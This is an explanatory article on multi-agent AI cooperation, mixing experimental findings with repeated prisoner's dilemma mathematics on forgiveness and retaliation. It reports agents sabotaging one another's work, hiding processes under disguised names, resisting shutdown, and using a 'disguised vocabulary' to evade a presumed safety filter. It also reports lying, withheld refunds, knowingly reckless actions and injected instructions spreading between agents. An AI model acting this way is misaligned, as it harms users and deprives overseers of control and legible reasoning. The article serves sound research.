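# How cooperating AI agents can tell exploitation from error and repair cooperation

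## What can go wrong between cooperating AI agents, and why is the cause hard to see?

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task over many steps, with tools, memory or messages, on behalf of a person or an organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's core loop as planning, acting and observing: the model chooses a step, carries it out with its tools, reads the outcome and starts again. These agents increasingly work with other agents, some of which serve other people. In game theory, an agent cooperates when it does its part in a joint arrangement and defects when it fails to, whatever the reason. Some defections are unintended errors. Others are exploitation, in which the agent deliberately defects for gain at the expense of a partner who cooperates. ("Deliberately" describes how the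 agent selects its actions and implies nothing about consciousness.) It matters a good deal which kind of defection an agent has met, because always retaliating turns accidents into lasting conflicts, and always forgiving invites exploitation. But the agent usually sees only the missing or damaged work, not the reason for it.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one example. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was rewriting part of a software library in the programming language Rust. It wrote the main file and its supporting modules and built the program. A sub-agent that Codex had launched to help then replaced the main file and the build settings with a different layout. Codex found a mixture of two designs and had to reconcile them before it could deliver anything. The sub-agent had nothing to gain from this, but a changed file looks the same no matter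 who changed it or why, and at least six explanations fit.

### Six causes of one overwritten file

A bug in the shared system can make an agent's contribution vanish even though the agent did everything right. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, found that a task tracker built on ordinary files loses entries when several agents write to it at once.

Cooperation can also fail because an agent misreads a message or never reads it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that orders coffee from a supplier's agent through a structured form, with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's side expects 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's side prepares 18 crates for 3 July. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents a message channel. The recipients left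 about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

The partner may lack the ability to do the task. Mediratta and colleagues also gave single agents two developers' requests at once, which removed any need to coordinate. In 92% of the failures that remained, the code did not do what the requests required.

A fourth possibility is conflicting instructions, which Mediratta and colleagues built their benchmark to study. One developer might ask for a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another for a list sorted in descending order, and each developer's agent rewrites the same line. One agent given both requests satisfied both in 62% of such contradictory cases, while two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, did so in 16% (both figures are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8). When the agents took turns, the second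 overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks, compared with 5% on tasks that only had to fit together. Access to the edit history raised overwriting across both kinds of task from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared the earlier edits with their own instructions, mistook them for incorrect attempts and replaced them. Agents can also mistake such a clash for malice, as they did in a code-migration experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

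An attacker may have compromised the partner. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker can plant instructions in text an agent will read, causing the agent to pass the attack on to the agents it deals with.

Finally, the partner may be exploiting the arrangement. Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites Claude agents that lied and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition.

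Each cause calls for a different response, and most of the responses do damage when the diagnosis is wrong.

| Cause | Remedy that fits | What a wrong remedy does |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the shared system | Repair the system and restore the lost work | Punishing the partner leaves the bug in place to strike again |
| Misread or unread message | Ask for clarification; agree on formats and on what the terms mean | Retaliation gives an honest partner a grievance of its own |
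| Lack of ability | Better tests, a smaller task or a more capable agent | Threats add no skill, and a bare second chance repeats the failure |
| Conflicting instructions | Refer the conflict to the users, or divide the work | If one agent prevails by force, the other's user loses without a hearing |
| Compromised agent | Isolate it and withdraw its permissions | Forgiveness gives the attacker another round |
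| Deliberate exploitation | Withhold cooperation or demand compensation | Patience and explanations make the next exploitation cheaper |

Punishment would help little in some of these rows, as an experiment by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, shows. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work on one codebase. When they began compiling the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini changed the test procedure so that each agent met different bugs in different files, and the agents could work in parallel again. A penalty for overwriting would at best have left 15 agents idle. The right remedy can also be very effective when the cause is lack of ability. When Mediratta and colleagues let the single agent debug against the tests, its success on contradictory cases rose from 62% to 98%.

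A failure can also have more than one cause, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure. The agents that overwrote "incorrect attempts" had conflicting instructions and also misread someone else's edit.

It is harder to say how often each cause occurs. Li and colleagues reviewed 1,062 runs and labelled 804 instances of coordination failure. A third of these (267) involved shared files or environments, and 120 were overwrites of a deliverable. Cemri and colleagues analysed seven multi-agent frameworks and attributed about 42% of failures to poor specification and 37% to breakdowns between agents, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures. The agents in these studies were working on a common task, so they had little reason to exploit each other. Error is therefore a sensible first guess within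 a team, but these figures can't be used to estimate how often each cause occurs among agents whose users have competing interests.

### Why the injured agent cannot see the cause

The researchers in these studies could sort failures by cause because they had evidence that the agents lacked. Mediratta and colleagues had separate tests for each agent's half of a contradictory task, which showed that in 58% of parallel agents' failures, each half worked alone and only the combination failed. An agent working in the repository has only its own instructions, the current state of the files and perhaps a message.

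An agent's message about its own work may not help much. In *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark in which two coding agents build features for the same software, one agent told its partner that it had already added a setting at particular lines. The partner was working on a separate copy of the code and could not check. In such a case, the two copies can merge without any warning even though the reported change is missing.

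The cause is even harder to see when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for its own principal (the person or organisation it represents) and kept its documents and tools in a closed environment. Some agents wrongly reported that nobody had provided a document, when another agent they had never contacted was holding it. One agent wrongly said that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could fetch pages by another route. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that an outsider cannot tell whether a false "not provided" is deliberate deception without the logs of the agent's environment. Those logs normally stay with the organisation that runs the agent.

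Agents also leave available evidence unused. In none of the runs did an agent fetch a source again to test another agent's factual claim.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study retaliation and forgiveness in a much barer setting, the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The standard payoffs to the agent whose choice is on the left are:

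| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, defecting scores higher whether the partner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S, so agents that take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 per round, less than they would get from steady cooperation.

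In a repeated game, defecting now can lower an agent's later payoffs. How much that loss counts in the agent's decision depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², and so on. δ can represent the agent's patience or the probability that there will be a next round.

Suppose both agents follow the harshest possible rule, permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns

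3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now collects 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives δ ≥ 1/2. With general payoffs the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At δ = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.3 the values are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat no longer deters defection. The threat is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. However, it requires an open-ended relationship. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

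It also requires that no agent makes a mistake. If each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, more than half of all pairs that follow this rule will permanently stop cooperating within 35 rounds, even though no agent meant to defect.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy. An agent that follows it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so it answers each defection with a single defection and cooperates again once its partner does. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. But when two agents both play tit-for-tat, a single error can make them take turns retaliating against each other.

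Errors in this game come in two forms. In an implementation error, an agent means to cooperate but defects by mistake. For example, it saves an old copy of a file over its partner's work, and both agents can check the repository and agree on what happened. In a perception error, an agent cooperates but its partner sees a defection. Sarkar's lost tracker entries could cause this. An agent finishes its share and records it, but the tracker drops the entry and the partner finds the task still open. The two agents now have different records. If the partner retaliates, the first agent sees an unprovoked attack and has reason to retaliate in turn. Having agents accept punishment for their own errors works for implementation errors but not for perception errors, because the punished agent has no record of doing anything wrong.

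### False accusation and missed exploitation

An agent can misjudge its partner in two ways. It can mistake an error for deliberate defection (a false accusation) or deliberate defection for an error (a missed exploitation).

An example with invented numbers shows how the two trade off. Suppose an honest agent accidentally overwrites its partner's work in one out of ten hand-offs, while an exploiter deliberately overwrites it in four out of ten and passes these off as accidents. The partner reviews ten hand-offs and treats the other agent as an exploiter if the number of overwrites reaches some threshold.

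| Overwrites needed to accuse | Honest agents falsely accused | Exploiters missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 17% |
| 4 | 1% | 38% |

With ten hand-offs, each step down the table spares more honest partners but lets more exploiters through, so no change of threshold improves both rates. More evidence can improve both, and twenty hand-offs with a threshold of five would bring them to about 4% and 5%. An agent that has been ignoring some of its evidence, like those that never checked a claim, can also improve both rates by starting to use it.

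Anthropic found the same dilemma in tests of trust. Some agents relied on a source that was lying to them, while some groups overrode the one member that had the decisive fact. Making all agents more sceptical would help them resist the liar, but it would also make groups more likely to dismiss a lone member who is right. Anderson describes the difficulty as a training problem, since developers want agents that others cannot exploit but that still avoid needless conflict. The lying and withheld refunds in Vending Bench Arena appeared after Anthropic had introduced training meant to make Claude resistant to adversarial agents. That is one case, and the training also had business-specific parts, but it suggests that training agents hard against exploitation can cause worse problems than an increase in false accusations.

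### What the simple game leaves out

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating player loses the same three points each time its partner defects. Real failures range in severity from a reformatted line to a payment that has already been sent. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed money or data to another organisation, its own organisation cannot reverse the step alone. The rule "copy the last move" does not specify how large a response should be.

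The game also has only two players. Li and colleagues describe a run in which a sub-agent replaced the shared copy of Git, the program that tracks changes to code, and later checks used the altered version. Such harm reaches agents that had no dealings with the one responsible, and if one of them retaliates by withholding its work from the common project, it also harms agents that did nothing wrong.

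Each agent also acts for a user, and its move may be the user's decision. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that withholding information is loyal when an agent is negotiating but a failure when it is covering up a security breach. Restoring cooperation between agents may not serve their users either. In several of Anthropic's runs, agents with incompatible instructions settled the conflict by a contest. In the game, this would count as restored cooperation, even though the losing agents gave up what their users had told them to do.

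Lastly, the game assumes that each player remains the same player from round to round and decides independently. But operators can copy an agent or give it a new purpose at will. If an operator can replace an agent with a fresh copy, the threat of permanent retaliation does little to deter that agent unless the copy inherits its record. Copies also tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. An outsider would find this hard to distinguish from a conspiracy.

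## Do current AI agents tell exploitation from error?

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents ruined one another's work though nobody meant any harm. The company had seen similar behaviour in real deployments. The researchers told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), each in a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Each instance worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on its own virtual machine, and all three could change the backend, which was on a fourth machine. The researchers watched each run for four hours and completed 120 runs per model.

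### The code-migration experiment

An agent in this position might install its Rust version and later find a TypeScript version running in its place, but it can't see the instruction the other agent is following. All the models quickly assumed the others were impeding them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the rival versions while protecting their own. Agents disabled one another's accounts and ran programs that kept shutting down the others' work. They gave these programs harmless-looking names to hide them, and some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

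Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to go on. In a truce, all the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. Some runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle, with dozens of conflicts still open when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

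According to Anthropic, agents ended the conflict when they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. In many of these runs they left apologies in the shared code, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background). In several Mythos 5 runs the agents instead agreed on a performance contest between the languages. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers how the other agents see the situation, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

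The 98% figure therefore measures how well Mythos 5 recovered from its first judgement, which was as wrong as the other models'. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and only later reversed the lockout and made peace, so the run still ended in a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that carry out tasks better don't necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force more quickly. On a live system, an hour-long lockout could do serious damage before the agents make peace.

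How a run ended also doesn't reliably show what the agents believed. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access because an endless fight over the server might leave the system unusable, though it described this step as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It apparently didn't see the others as enemies. If it had gone ahead, the run would have counted as settled by force, even though the decision didn't rest on a false accusation. An agent might likewise accept a truce only because it is losing.

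False accusations are hard to correct in this setting because they soon come true. The first overwrite is a side effect of another agent's orders. But once the affected agent responds by shutting down the other's work, the other agent faces deliberate sabotage, and the latest events give it reason to retaliate. To end the conflict, an agent has to work out how it began and consider that its own countermeasures look like an attack to the others.

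The experiment can only measure false accusations. No agent had orders to exploit the others, so an agent that forgave everything would have had a perfect score. To measure missed exploitation, the researchers would need runs in which one agent really does set out to wreck the others' work, and perhaps offers a false truce while it carries on. A model that made peace with such a saboteur in 98% of runs would be easy prey. (Anthropic's separate test with lying informants comes closer to measuring this mistake.)

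All three agents in a run were also instances of the same model, which may have made a truce easier. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios (*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*). They found that models cooperate with copies of themselves because they expect a copy to choose as they do, and that they also cooperate with a stranger whose choices are correlated with their own. Mythos 5 might reach fewer truces with another company's agent, because it would have less reason to expect that agent to think as it does. It is also unclear whether the truces are a by-product of greater capability or whether Anthropic trained the model to cooperate.

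### An accidental fight between instances

Mythos 5 agents had already had a similar conflict without anyone staging it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in June, describes the conflict, which occurred in a slightly broken scaffold (the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools). Many independent Mythos 5 agents shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised their processes' names or launched decoys, and some wrote background scripts that shut down duplicates.

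Some of these agents also wrongly blamed a safety filter for stopping their processes. They assumed it was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". If the filter had existed, this would have been an attempt to evade a safety measure. Even without a filter, it makes the agents' reasoning harder for people to follow. A wrong diagnosis can therefore also damage the relationship between agents and the people who supervise them.

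The card also reports that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In some of these cases, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware it was overstepping. If the same is true of fights between agents, a more accurate diagnosis won't always prevent them, because an agent may know it is going too far and continue.

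One incident in faulty software can't show how often agents clash in ordinary use. The code-migration experiment can't either, because the researchers built a conflict into every run.

### Forgiveness in repeated games

Repeated games are much cheaper to run, and researchers can decide exactly what the partner does. Early results suggested that some models were very lenient. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 was exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated. Some leniency made sense, because an opponent that defects at random in 10% of rounds looks the same as an honest agent with a 10% error rate. These models are now several generations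 old.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested newer models by giving them both players' moves from the previous round and asking for their next move, repeating each situation 50 times. The prompts used the standard payoffs but called the two options L and R and avoided the game's usual wording. When the partner had just defected on a cooperating model, four of the five models always defected in return. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated in 13 of 50 trials.

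The models differed more right after they had defected on a cooperating partner. This matters for recovery, because an agent that defects by accident is in that situation in the next round. Pal and colleagues added no errors, but their figures can be used to calculate what would follow one accidental defection between two copies of the same model, assuming that both copies see the same moves and keep to the recorded frequencies.

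| Model | Cooperated after its partner exploited it | Cooperated after it exploited its partner | Calculated result of one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 27 of 50 | Mutual cooperation returns after about 3 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 49 of 50 | Mutual cooperation returns after about 4 rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | Mutual cooperation returns after 9 or 10 rounds |
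| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | The copies take turns defecting until another error occurs |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Both copies keep defecting |

(The round counts are averages. They also depend on what the models do after mutual defection: Claude always cooperated, Llama did so in 28 of 50 trials, Gemini in 21 and GPT-4o in none. For GPT-5 the calculation assumes that it always cooperates.)

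If two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, A and B, play each other and A defects by mistake, A cooperates again in the next round while B retaliates. A has now been exploited, so it retaliates just as B returns to cooperation, and they keep alternating. Each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Claude's strategy, usually called Forgiver, won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues held between the five models' strategies, but they ran the tournaments without errors, which hides much of this weakness.

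GPT-5 recovers fastest even though it never forgives an exploiter in the next round. Nearly half the time, the copy that made the mistake defects again in the same round that its partner retaliates, and then both return to cooperation. So an agent's immediate reaction to a defection doesn't alone determine whether the pair will recover.

Llama, the one model that forgave, stopped doing so when Pal and colleagues told the models that the game would end after each round with some probability. It switched to permanent retaliation even when that probability was only 1%. Other sentences had similarly large effects. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, and "Be a saint" made every model but Llama cooperate unconditionally. A business could easily put something like the first sentence in its agent's instructions without intending to change how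 the agent treats accidents. Showing the models more history also changed their behaviour. When Claude could see the last two rounds, it defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play entire matches against each other and against ten classic strategies. They ran seven tournaments with the standard payoffs and collected almost 32,000 moves, each with the model's written reason. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, with catastrophic results in hostile environments. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving and was willing to restore cooperation even after an opponent had exploited it.

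The two studies tested different models and measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 never forgave. An agent that retaliates once and then makes peace is forgiving over a whole match, but unforgiving if only its next move is counted.

In one of the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros quote, Gemini makes the kind of misjudgement that turns errors into feuds. It was playing against generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and defects only in reply to a defection. In the fourth round, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and it defected because the opponent "seems likely to defect as well". Both of the opponent's defections must have been replies to Gemini's own, so Gemini was treating retaliation it had provoked as evidence of the opponent's character.

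The noise in these matches came from a player that chose its moves at random. There were no accidental defections, so this is a different problem from a well-meaning partner that sometimes defects by accident. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models respond within a few rounds when an opponent changes its strategy mid-game. That helps against a partner that turns hostile, but an agent can notice a change without knowing the cause.

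### What happens when researchers add errors

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did add errors when testing four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 75 complete strategies for the repeated game, 25 meant to be aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral, and then turned them into computer programs. Each model did this under three styles of prompt. The programs played 1,000-round matches with the standard payoffs. In the noisy version, each player's move had a 10% chance of flipping in every round, so only 81% of rounds went as both players intended.

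The next step was a simulation of natural selection. Twelve agents, four of each attitude, competed in a process that favours copies of the agents that score well. Each simulation continued until only one attitude was left, and Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 for each condition. These are the results for the default prompt (in the remaining runs, the neutral agents took over):

| Model that wrote the strategies | Aggressive agents took over: no errors | Aggressive agents took over: 10% errors | Cooperative agents took over: no errors | Cooperative agents took over: 10% errors |
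|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 49% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 53% | 47% |

Errors helped aggressive agents in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. Averaged over the three prompts, they reduced the share of cooperative takeovers by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 for each of the other two models. The largest fall, from 70% to 42%, was for GPT-5.4 Mini under the prompt that had it criticise and rewrite its own strategies. Claude's share hardly changed under that prompt (39% without errors and 41% with them), but it had less room to fall because aggressive agents already took over in 23% of the runs without errors.

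Zúñiga Bolívar also started some simulations with eight aggressive agents out of twelve. Without errors, aggressive agents always took over in less than 67% of runs, which was their starting share. With errors, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Errors seem to do the most damage where many agents are hostile, which is also where an agent has the most reason to be suspicious.

The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 13 percentage points to errors in an earlier study, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 6, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The later study also used only a single set of strategies per model and prompt. It tested how robust those strategies are, but not the models' judgement during a game, because a finished program can't consider whether a strange move was an accident, as a live agent could. It covered only implementation errors, because both players saw the flipped move.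 The strategies might do worse with perception errors.

### Do the results depend on the wording?

The sentences Pal and colleagues added gave the models new goals or information. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that even changes that should make no difference can have very large effects. They had two copies of a model play ten rounds with the standard payoffs, changed one feature of the prompt at a time, and repeated every condition 30 times.

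One was the persona, a short description of the agent as strategic and out to maximise its payoff. The agents read it as plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table. Another was the framing, which presented the same payoffs in the language of game theory, morality or risk. The last was memory, the history of the game, which the agents saw as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The figures below give the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

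| Model | Persona format | Framing of the game | Memory format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose persona and in 23.0% with the bullet list. The memory format mattered much less, and only GPT-5.2's result there was statistically significant. (Gemini's 9.0 points for framing weren't significant either.)

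The same change of persona had a smaller effect when GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies, about 27 points on average. The effect was probably larger between two copies because they react to each other, so a slightly greater tendency to defect provokes retaliation, which provokes further retaliation. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to persona when they played against copies of themselves, but DeepSeek was less sensitive.

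These findings make it risky to call any model forgiving or unforgiving on the basis of one prompt. Llama's 13 acts of forgiveness in 50 trials, for example, show only how it responded to a particular text. In an earlier version of the audit, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues argue that the strength of a claim should match the range of variations it has survived. They accept that all empirical methods are sensitive to design choices, but reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this. They answer critics who find such checks too expensive by saying that exploratory work needs fewer of them than work that guides policy.

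They mainly target research that uses language models as stand-ins for people, where a result that depends on bullet points is an artefact. But that dependence matters to anyone who wants to know how AI agents will behave. If a prompt's layout can move an agent from almost constant cooperation to frequent defection, two companies could deploy the same model with equivalent instructions and end up with one trustworthy agent and one exploitative one. A partner would have good reason to see the second agent's defections as deliberate, although its operator asked for the same behaviour as the first agent's.

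### Should researchers measure something else?

Some researchers in cooperative AI doubt that more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma will help much. The games are so simple that results may not carry over to real work. But in more complex scenarios, it is hard to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability. Language models were also almost certainly trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, and may recognise that someone is testing them. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test.

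An agent may also cooperate only because it has not noticed that it could gain by defecting. Pal and colleagues found that in games of exactly ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 cooperated in the last round, although defecting there gives a higher payoff. This could reflect good will or poor strategy. If it is poor strategy, a more capable model may stop cooperating.

The alternative is to measure the properties of agents that affect whether they cooperate. Researchers would first establish how a property changes the outcome when agents interact, then use many different tasks to measure how strongly a given agent has it. Several of the proposed properties are directly relevant to telling exploitation from error: how well an agent judges whether others are trustworthy, what it assumes about agents it knows nothing about, and how easily others can take advantage of it. The code-migration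 experiment suggests that Claude models assume hostility too readily when something interferes with their work. A test of this tendency could use dozens of kinds of interference, with and without a hostile agent behind them.

The approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties. An agent might judge trustworthiness well in a questionnaire and still retaliate under pressure, as agents did in the code-migration runs. Anthropic found that all its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but did not tend to act on this without prompting. Researchers would still need simulations to check whether the measured properties predict what agents do. Developers currently publish few tests of either kind. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in developers' system cards are Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for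 Claude Opus 5.

There are also good reasons to keep the simple games. Fixed payoffs and a fixed set of moves let researchers change one thing and attribute the result to it, which is how Ye and colleagues discovered the effect of the persona's format. Similarly, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses opponents with fixed strategies so that every model faces the same behaviour and differences in the results come from the models. Pal and colleagues point out that researchers who know a model's strategy can calculate how it would fare against opponents it has never met, and they propose their method as a standard way to track new models. Simple games also need fewer resources. Pal and colleagues based their study on about 40,000 short queries, whereas 120 four-hour runs with three agents take up to 1,440 agent-hours for each model.

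In a simple game, researchers can also be certain why a partner defected, which is rarely possible in a shared codebase. A researcher could give a model two partners that both defect in 10% of rounds. One would defect at random, because some of its moves are flipped, and the other would defect deliberately, each time after building trust through a long run of cooperation. The researcher could then count how often the model punishes the partner whose moves were flipped and how often it keeps cooperating with the exploiter, and repeat the test with different personas and wordings. None of the repeated-game studies above reports both rates for a live agent.

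## How much forgiveness keeps one mistake from becoming a feud?

An agent that can't see why its partner defected can still follow a rule that allows for mistakes. Game theorists have studied such rules since the 1980s, when they found that tit-for-tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments, breaks down if players make errors. Several rules fix this, but all have drawbacks. Some lose more points after each accident or let an exploiter gain more, and one fails when the two agents remember different events.

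### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose agents A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

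The two agents keep swapping roles and average 2.5 points each. Only another error can stop this.

The next error may also make things worse. Suppose A is about to defect and B to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and the feud ends. If B defects by mistake, both defect and then keep copying each other's defection. *Include noise*, part of the manual for the Axelrod library, which simulates such tournaments, gives a ten-round example. A flipped move in round 4 starts a feud, and another in round 8 leaves both players defecting.

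To find the long-run average, let every move flip with a small probability ε, from cooperation to defection or the reverse. Let c, f and d be the shares of rounds that the pair spends in mutual cooperation, feuding and mutual defection. An error by either agent turns mutual cooperation into a feud, which happens in about 2εc of all rounds. During a feud, an error by one agent restores cooperation and an error by the other leads to mutual defection, each in about εf of rounds. Errors turn mutual defection back into a feud in about 2εd of rounds. Over a long match, moves into and out of each state must balance, so f = 2c = 2d. The pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half feuding. Each agent is the exploiter in half of the feuding rounds, so it averages

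(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the same formula in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who choose every move by tossing a coin would do just as well.

The result doesn't depend on the error rate, so rare errors eventually do as much damage as common ones, but more slowly. With ε = 1%, each agent's expected payoff is still 2.81 in round 20 and falls to 2.38 by round 100. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) describes this effect, stating that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

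Software errors probably do more harm than this, because they seldom turn defection into cooperation. A crash can stop an agent from delivering its work, but it will rarely make an agent deliver work it meant to withhold. If errors only turn cooperation into defection, every pair of tit-for-tat players eventually gets stuck in permanent mutual defection. At an error rate of 1%, this takes about 150 rounds on average. The first error comes after about 50 rounds and starts a feud in which the agents take turns defecting. After about 100 more rounds, the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake.

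### Forgiving some defections at random

An agent that plays generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After a defection, it forgives with some probability q and retaliates otherwise. Each defection in a feud between two such agents provokes another with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of retaliations after one accident is

(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + … = (1 − q)/q.

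With q = 1/3, an accident leads to two further retaliations on average. With q = 1/10 it leads to nine.

A higher q ends feuds sooner but makes defection more attractive. Take a partner that defects once against a generous agent and then goes back to cooperating. It gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner R − S = 3. The defection doesn't pay as long as

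T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

A partner that defects in every round collects T when the agent forgives and P when it doesn't. Its average stays at or below the reward for cooperation if

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

No other plan does better, because the agent responds only to its partner's last move. The partner can cooperate steadily, defect steadily or alternate, and alternating just repeats the one-off defection. Both conditions must hold, so an agent can safely forgive at most one defection in three.

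These limits apply to a partner that values future rounds as much as the present one. If it discounts the next round by δ, the threat of retaliation shrinks and the limits become

q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)) and q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(T − P)).

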